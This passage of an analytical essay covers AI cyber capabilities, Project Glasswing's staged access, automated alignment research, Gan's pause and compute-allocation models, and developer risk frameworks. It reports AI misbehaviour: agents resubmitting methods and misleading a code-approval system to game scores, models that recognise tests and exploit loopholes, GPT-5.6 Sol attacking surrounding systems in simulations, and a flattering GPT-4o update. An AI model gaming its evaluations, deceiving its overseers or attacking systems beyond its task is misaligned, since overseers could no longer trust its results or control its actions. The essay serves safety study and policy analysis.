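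A controlled comparison could show how far coding skill can be separated from attacking skill. A developer could make four copies of a model after its initial training on text and give each the same amount of further training on ordinary coding. The first copy would get no other kind of training, the second would also learn to find and repair flaws, the third would also learn to build exploits, and the fourth would also get training meant to reduce its attacking skill. Extra coding practice could make up any difference in the total amount of training. Researchers would then test every copy on ordinary programming, finding flaws, building exploits and attacking whole networks.

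If the third copy were much better than the first at building exploits but no better at programming, leaving out attack training would be worthwhile. If the second copy were nearly as good as the third at building exploits, it would show that teaching a model to defend software also teaches it to attack. The fourth copy would show whether a developer can lower a model's attacking skill without making it a worse programmer, which the results for Opus 4.7 cannot establish.

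The developer would have to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes, because model size makes the existing evidence hard to interpret. If the gap stayed the same as models grew, that would support the idea that developers can choose capabilities by choosing training tasks. If the gap shrank, leaving out attack training would only delay the dangerous skill, and the delay would get shorter with each larger model.

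## Whether defenders can get a new capability first and use the time

A developer that can't separate a capability's defensive uses from its use in attacks can still give defenders a head start by giving selected users access before general release, which is called staged access. The makers of a hospital's record system could then find and fix flaws in it before criminals have a comparable model.

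How well this works depends on two lengths of time. Let R be the time defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair everywhere, counted from the day they get the capability. Let H be the head start, meaning the time until attackers have a comparable capability. The exposed period is

R − H, or zero if that is negative.

The table applies the formula to two invented cases, a web browser that updates itself and a medical device that a technician has to update by hand.

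| Months needed to | Browser | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaw | 1 | 3 |
| Write the repair | 0.5 | 1 |
| Install it everywhere | 0.5 | 14 |
| **Total repair time, R** | **2** | **18** |
| Head start, H | 6 | 6 |
| **Exposed period** | **0** | **12** |

A longer head start would not help the browser. For the device, doubling the head start to 12 months cuts the exposed period to six months, while installing the repair twice as fast cuts it to five.

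The formula treats flaws one at a time, but a real program has many. Some attacks need only one flaw that the defenders missed, while others need several. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four flaws in one browser exploit. Repairing any of them would probably have stopped it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staged access on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to its *Project Glasswing* web page. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. Two open-source security programmes received $2.5 million of the donations and the Apache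 Software Foundation received $1.5 million, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

At launch, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That was partly because the search had run for only several weeks and because experts checked serious findings before reporting them to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is close to the first case in the table, because Mozilla controls the code and most copies update themselves. But the partners have published little about how many of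 the 10,000 flaws they repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly.

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard for that open-source part. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

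| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released more than 500 further patches in these five months, but for each one they received six or seven new reports, so the backlog tripled.

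Defenders are limited by how fast people can check and patch flaws. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check what the model finds, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 checked findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 without an independent check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything. In May, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

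### How to read the repair figures

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, calls the project's results a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 repairs by November, and only 15 of those since early September. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* puts this broader count at 421 in September, so maintainers released about 200 patches in the two months in which VulnCheck counted 15.

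The broader count is still small, but some of the reports never needed a patch, so the 12% in the table probably understates the share of important flaws that have one. The security firms' 94% rate of real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings. The widely used program curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. Its lead developer had published 34 of them by early November, according to VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict.

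VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start would also keep this number low, because defenders would fix the flaws before attackers could use them, so the figure doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated.

### How long the head start was

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI needed much less time. Its GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack within weeks of Mythos Preview, at first in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, AISI had recorded a success rate of 3 in 10, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

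Defenders can keep their head start when a second closed model appears, because its developer can also block attacks and ban users. An open-weight model of equal skill would end it, since nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short, separate tasks, but on a simulated network attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

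If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. AISI warns against this inference because the lag up to spring does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The next test suggested that they could not do so immediately. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed far below the newest closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block attacks. The head start over attackers who rely on open-weight models therefore lasted at least three and a half months.

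If H was six months, it would have ended in early October. At the start of November, maintainers had still not patched 88% of the flaws reported to them. Even allowing for false alarms and recent reports, R was longer than H for much of the open-source software in the project. There is too little published data to tell whether the same was true of the partners' own products.

The head start may also have applied mainly to exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. Epoch AI also doubted that the model was better at finding flaws, but saw a clear jump in its ability to build exploits. If they are right, attackers could already find many of these flaws in April using other models.

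### What the tests show about real attacks

The simulation that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed had no active defenders, and its designers had planted a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to follow. In December, AISI reported on a harder test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no planted route to the target, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classes as a Critical cyber risk, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

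Even this network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result better reflects what someone who stole the models' parameters could do than what an ordinary customer could do. But the tests may also understate what attackers can do, because AISI did not measure how much a model helps a human expert, and a larger budget might improve the models' results.

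Cost matters too, because an attacker can keep trying. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt with Opus 4.6 and estimated $1.19 for one with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the target did not notice the failures, a model that succeeded in 5% of attempts at the lower price would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, for a total of roughly $60.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked a real company, but no criminal was directing them. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions in passing that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. One case doesn't establish how often this happens. A six-month lag on AISI's tests therefore measures only skill. Attacks may come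 later than the lag suggests, or earlier if skilled people make up for what the model lacks.

### Whether software favours defenders in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, and cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared. But maintainers now run them constantly on important open-source projects, and such tools have become a normal part of defence.

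The general argument is that a defender can search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Suppose a new program has 100 flaws and a model finds 90% of them. If the developer scans and repairs first, ten are left, and an attacker using an equally good model finds about nine instead of 90. If the two models tend to miss the same flaws, the attacker finds fewer still. Each repair also protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to keep finding new flaws.

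This argument is convincing for new code whose developers can afford to search it. It applies less to the years before such code replaces what people use today, and Carlini and colleagues themselves expect a rough transition. The ten remaining flaws are also a problem when a better model arrives, so defenders need a head start with every generation of models.

Old systems are the hardest case. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers patched it, but Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. If a device never receives updates, R is infinite and no head start is long enough. Its owners have to rely on measures that don't depend on a patch, such as isolating the device, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping logs to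 detect intrusions.

Patches can also help attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to work out what was wrong, and Mythos Preview can turn a known but not yet widely patched flaw into a working exploit. If the slowest users take 60 days to install a patch and attackers take 30 days to build an exploit from it, those users are exposed for 30 days. If a model builds the exploit in one day, they are exposed for 59 days. Security researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw for about 45 days after a patch, but they can't hide the changed code. Secrecy is also harder when a project receives too many reports. For this reason, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October.

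### Who gets the head start

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It favoured those whose software many others use, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to spread the benefit, because users of a partner's software get the fixes without needing access themselves. But it does not help a small water company whose weakness is a reused password, and most countries have no partner. About 200 organisations had such tools by June, and Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need them.

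Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to widen access without handing over the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund to provide free use to people who secure open-source software. Offering scans looks like a better form of staged access than choosing a few hundred recipients, although a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if the person requesting it stole the code.

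Whoever chooses the recipients also gains power over everyone else. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and its competitors had to wait. Anthropic now expands direct access together with the American government, in which other countries have no say. Anthropic also decides which flaws to report first. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the record, but not whether it treated the people waiting fairly. Buterin wanted defensive technology to avoid this kind of dependence on a central authority.

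### Biology and other fields

A head start of a few months helps defenders much less in biology. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. Vaccinating half the world's population took about another year. If R is 23 months and defenders get six months' notice, people are exposed for 17 months. Detection networks, air filters and stocks of protective equipment also take years to build and install.

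A model that finds a software flaw can often write the repair too, but in biology a model can speed up the design of a vaccine far more than its clinical trials or production. Defenders also cannot vaccinate people against a pathogen that nobody has identified. The length of the head start in biology is unknown, since AISI says its results for cyber skills do not carry over to other capabilities. Biological defence therefore has to begin before the dangerous capability exists, with protection that works against many pathogens. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a partial exception, because a supplier can update its screening software quickly.

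Staged access suits systems that one organisation controls, can repair within weeks and can update automatically, such as cloud services, browsers and phones. It also suits monitoring, because defenders benefit as soon as they have the tool. One partner bank, for example, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Staged access works poorly for factory equipment, old medical devices and open-source projects run by a few volunteers, unless somebody pays for the slow parts of the repair.

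### The data that would settle it

To judge whether defenders used their time well, researchers need to know when the model found each serious flaw, when the maintainer learned of it, when a patch came out, when half and then 90% of users had installed the patch, and when the first known attack occurred. The number of flaws found is almost no help. The partners could publish the average times between these dates without revealing any particular flaw. Researchers should use the maintainer's severity ratings, since Claude's are often too high.

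Researchers could measure the head start directly instead of estimating it from general tests. They could give each new open-weight model unpatched code containing 100 serious flaws from Project Glasswing. The head start for those flaws would end when a model first found and exploited half of them. The flaws' details would have to be unpublished when the model was trained, since it might otherwise have memorized them.

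A fair test of the project would also need a comparison group. Anthropic could identify more eligible software projects than it can help, choose at random which to help first, and compare how many serious flaws remain in each group after six months. If the projects helped first were no safer by the time attackers had the same capability, the money would be better spent on paying people to write and install repairs than on finding more flaws.

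## Whether safety research can be automated before the rest of AI research

The length of a head start depends on how fast AI research moves. If AI systems doubled the speed of that research, a six-month lead would shrink to three months, but a hospital would still need as long as before to update its devices. People would also have less time to notice other side effects of one generation of models before the next arrived. Many writers therefore care more about when AI starts to automate AI research than about the timing of any other capability.

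Proponents hope that AI will speed up safety research before the rest of AI research, especially work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. People would carefully check the first automated researcher and use it to align a stronger successor, which would then help align the next one. For this reason, Forethought includes automated safety research on its list of applications to bring forward.

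*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this plan could fail. An AI doing the research could have hidden aims and sabotage the work. People and AI together could fail to find a solution, and know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI noticed, leading developers to wrongly believe the next system was safe. The paper focuses on undetected errors because they could occur even if every AI doing the research were honest. Much alignment research requires judgement, and nobody has a reliable way to check the answers.

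### What automated safety researchers have done

AI has had some success on safety problems that researchers can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out partly at Anthropic, covered ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and made-up facts. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open-weight model to reduce it. Each agent read earlier research, wrote training code, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the test scores to decide what to try next. The agents shared their results and could continue for 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or use the test questions.

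Each method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall.

The top-scoring method for each problem also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to most of the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

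Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150. Test scores contain some luck, so the highest of 150 probably overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that agents can do a lot of trial and error cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150 paid to a human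 researcher.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. They still relied on human work because they read the published literature first. In one run on sycophancy without the literature, they closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

Another experiment came closer to the hoped-for sequence of one model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten problems.

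A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the system that approved their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

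The study's main limitation is that every problem came with a test. The agents would have no score to improve for a side effect that nobody had anticipated. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier generations, but they have not yet built one. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

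### How much AI research Claude leads

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's overall AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest of six levels on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the highest level, AI works without any human involvement, and Anthropic says that none of the work it measured has reached that level.

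According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists. If Claude overrates its own contribution, 26% is too high. The increase since February is more reliable if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

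The 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If it were a share of working time and Claude finished that work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also does large parts of most other tasks under closer direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the speed had doubled.

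Neither source shows whether safety research can be automated before other AI research. Chen and colleagues show that agents can automate one kind of safety research, but they did not give the same agents a capability problem for comparison. Anthropic's 26% covers all its AI research, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads more or less of the safety work. In one week of July, about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research went to safety. For research driven by AI, Mint gives about 12%, so most of that computing power would still have gone elsewhere. The higher share might mean that automation currently favours safety work, but the data cover only one week, and computing power is a poor measure of work that relies heavily on human expertise.

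### Why safety and capability research are hard to separate

The agents in the alignment study had to do much of the same work as capability researchers: read papers, write training code and raise test scores. If a developer replaced the ten safety tests with coding tests, the same agents could look for ways to improve a model's coding. Capability research may even be easier to automate, because its results are often easier to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but a safety failure may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

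Safety methods can also make a system more useful. A model that invents fewer facts, or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page, can do work that a company would not have given its predecessor. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which was important in making ChatGPT popular.

Richard Ren and colleagues studied this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of models capability scores based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely results on each safety test correlated with those scores. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on these tests just by building a more capable model. More capable models did worse on a test that penalises hazardous knowledge, with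 a correlation of about −0.9. The models are now several generations old, so the figures may have changed, but the same check is useful for any new safety test.

Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing each model with a retrained copy of itself, so the improvement cannot come from using a larger model. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. But a method that raised those scores would have passed this check, so the study does not show how often safety work makes a model more capable.

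### A delay during which safety research stands still

If safety research doesn't get ahead on its own, a developer could slow capability research to give it time. The economist Li Gan has modelled this choice in two preprints from late 2026 that have not yet been peer reviewed. They share a model and most of their numbers, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Gan used Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and reports checking the results.

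Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a single developer that follows whatever rule a regulator sets. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. The developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is

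λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of operating the current model, k is the step risk of each advance in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Safety research adds to S at an unknown rate. Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which gives an H of 1.386. These figures are judgements, and the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is only 5% to 10%.

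Suppose the developer pauses capability research for δ months and then continues exactly as it would have done. If w is the hazard of the current model, A is the hazard still to come, and m is the rate at which knowledge grows during the pause, H changes by

−[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × (mA − w)

The pause lowers the risk only if mA, the benefit of learning, exceeds w, the danger of operating the current model during the pause. If m is zero, the pause adds wδ to the hazard. The table applies this to a 12-month pause at the start, with w = 0.00235 and A = 1.386.

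| What happens during the pause | m | Hazard during the pause | Hazard afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 1.386 | 75% |
| Safety research makes no progress | 0 | 0.028 | 1.386 | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers, and safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.827 | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 0.086 | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
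| Safety research also gets the computing power freed by the pause | 0.186 | 0.011 | 0.149 | 15% |

A year's delay slightly increases the danger if nobody learns anything, and greatly reduces it if safety research gets the extra computing power. The AI Futures Project judged that outside risk assessment with a legal limit would lower the danger to about 40%. Gan treated that policy as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match that figure, so the 40% is an assumption rather than a finding.

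The benefit also depends on when the pause happens. If safety research continues as usual, pausing for another month does more harm than good after about month 16, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the hazard can still be prevented. The best time to pause could still be later than the start of the period if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom assumed, and if early knowledge loses value as models change. If productivity tripled over the period and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best 12-month pause would start in month 9.

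Gan finds one exception to the rule that a pause lowers risk only if safety progress is made during it. If computing power keeps growing during an early pause, the developer advances faster after resuming and spends less time at the dangerous later levels. In the example, this lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during the pause. But if faster advances are more dangerous in themselves, catching up quickly could raise the risk.

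### Promising a limit on both danger and delay

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a set limit and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. Gan sets the limit at about 0.05 for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit. If every chip were used for safety research, researchers would need at least 17 months to reduce the hazard to the limit, which fits within the 30 months available. If they were half as productive as assumed, they would need 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

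The promises are therefore impossible to keep if productivity may be below 57% of the assumed value. Above 69%, one policy is certain to work, in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then repeats the original 18-month path. By then, that path would take only an eighth of the developer's computing power and the rest would go to safety, so customers would get nothing for 30 months. At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least the assumed value, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose about 4% of the value of five years' service instead of 13%.

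Like Bostrom's model, Gan's assumes that safety research reduces the whole hazard, including harms that nobody has noticed. If the knowledge gained during the pause had no effect on a fifth of the later hazard, the best result in the table would be about 34% instead of 15%. If just 2% of the final model's hazard were unaffected by safety research, that 2% alone would exceed the limit on monthly hazard, however long the delay.

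### How much computing power safety research should get

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same hazard equation to ask who should give up computing power for safety. In the model, the developer initially allocates 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, with limits on how much service customers can lose and a maximum delay of 12 months.

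If the developer is willing to let customers lose 11.5% of the value of their service during the period, it can raise the safety share to 14.8% without delaying any capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the safety budget early lowers it further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Returns on safety spending diminish quickly, since Gan assumes that doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

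Taking computing power from capability research would delay better models, but it becomes the cheaper option if customers cannot use the chips freed when the research ends, or if capability research starts with a large share of the computing power. In the example, it becomes cheaper once that share exceeds 64%. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so capability research's share may be lower.

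Gan then asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the split before knowing how safety research works. Across ten versions of the model in which safety work does not improve capabilities, the best fixed split is within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would choose. In the three versions where it does, the loss can reach 5.9 points. A regulator who knew of this effect would choose more safety research, because it reduces both the delay and the loss to customers.

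These results are consistent with the other preprint, although productivity seems to matter much less here. A regulator can choose a reasonable split without knowing how productive safety research is, but cannot promise a particular level of safety. The same fixed split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe in a version where the danger continues after the period ends.

### What researchers would need to measure

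Developers could have outside raters estimate the share of work that AI leads in safety research and in capability research, and publish the two figures separately. If the safety share rose first and stayed higher, that would suggest safety research is being automated first, as hoped. Developers would also need to report how quickly each kind of research reaches its goals, since AI might lead most of the safety work and still make little progress.

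Researchers could compare safety and capability research directly by giving the same AI agents equal time and computing power for each. Human teams would work on the same problems and could revise their methods after seeing results. The kind of research in which the agents were faster relative to the human teams would be the one that gains more from automation. Researchers could also test whether every safety method improves capabilities, not only whether it reduces them.

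It is hardest to measure how much a month of safety research reduces real danger and whether the improvement lasts in stronger models. Researchers could begin to measure this by planting several hidden faults in a model and telling the agents about only half of them. If the agents' methods also removed the other half, and the repairs survived further training, the assumption that safety research reduces all hazards together would be more believable. If the agents fixed only the faults they were told about, faster safety research would protect much less against unanticipated side effects.

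## How developers and governments decide under competition

Developers cannot wait for measurements like these before deciding what to train and release. Most leading developers name a danger, measure how close each new model comes to posing it, and add safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary.

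### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. For cyberattack skills it has a High threshold and, above that, a Critical one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
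- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

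Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public between June and August. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

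The classification obliged OpenAI to guard against criminals using the model and against the model acting without permission. OpenAI had to guard against unauthorized actions by the model during development too. It trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. On tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests.

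The threshold did change OpenAI's behaviour. The company also seems to have read its own definition cautiously, since the first condition mentions "many" systems and the published expert tests covered only a few. But OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. That last judgement is the hardest for outsiders to check, because about one forbidden request in twelve still got past the model's refusals and only OpenAI knows how many of those its other filters would have caught.

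### Harms that cross no threshold

A developer's safety framework requires tests and safeguards only for the harms it lists. In April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its framework that tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Later that month it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The update crossed no threshold because none of the three categories covered flattery. OpenAI's 2023 version had tracked persuasion, but the new one did not.

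Thresholds can also miss a listed danger, because they measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the agents that carried it out were below the company's top threshold for cyber risk.

A discovery in November is harder to classify. Unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A new algorithm is neither an exploit for a particular system nor a completed attack, so this result alone would not meet either of OpenAI's conditions for Critical. The discovery also affects quantum-resistant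 encryption, the best example of a defense developed before the threat it was meant to counter.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act too early or too late. The dilemma has worsened as testing has become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies responded by adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI used the same reasoning on 7 August. This is a sensible response to weak tests, but it only works for dangers that someone has already identified.

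*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments pass laws that produce evidence. California's governor requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on frontier AI. It recommends that developers publish information about their safety practices and testing, that the law protect outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and that people report harms after release. Lawmakers would use thresholds to decide which companies the rules cover, and could base the thresholds on a different measure if the original stopped being useful.

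Incident reporting helps most with unanticipated side effects, because a hospital can report a harm that no developer thought of. How much it helps depends on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them with a list, so developers don't have to report harms outside that list.

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Act uses this term more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. The developer then takes on the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which are to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk includes effects that are "actual or reasonably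 foreseeable", so a harm that nobody could foresee comes under it only after it has happened. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code also have to look for others.

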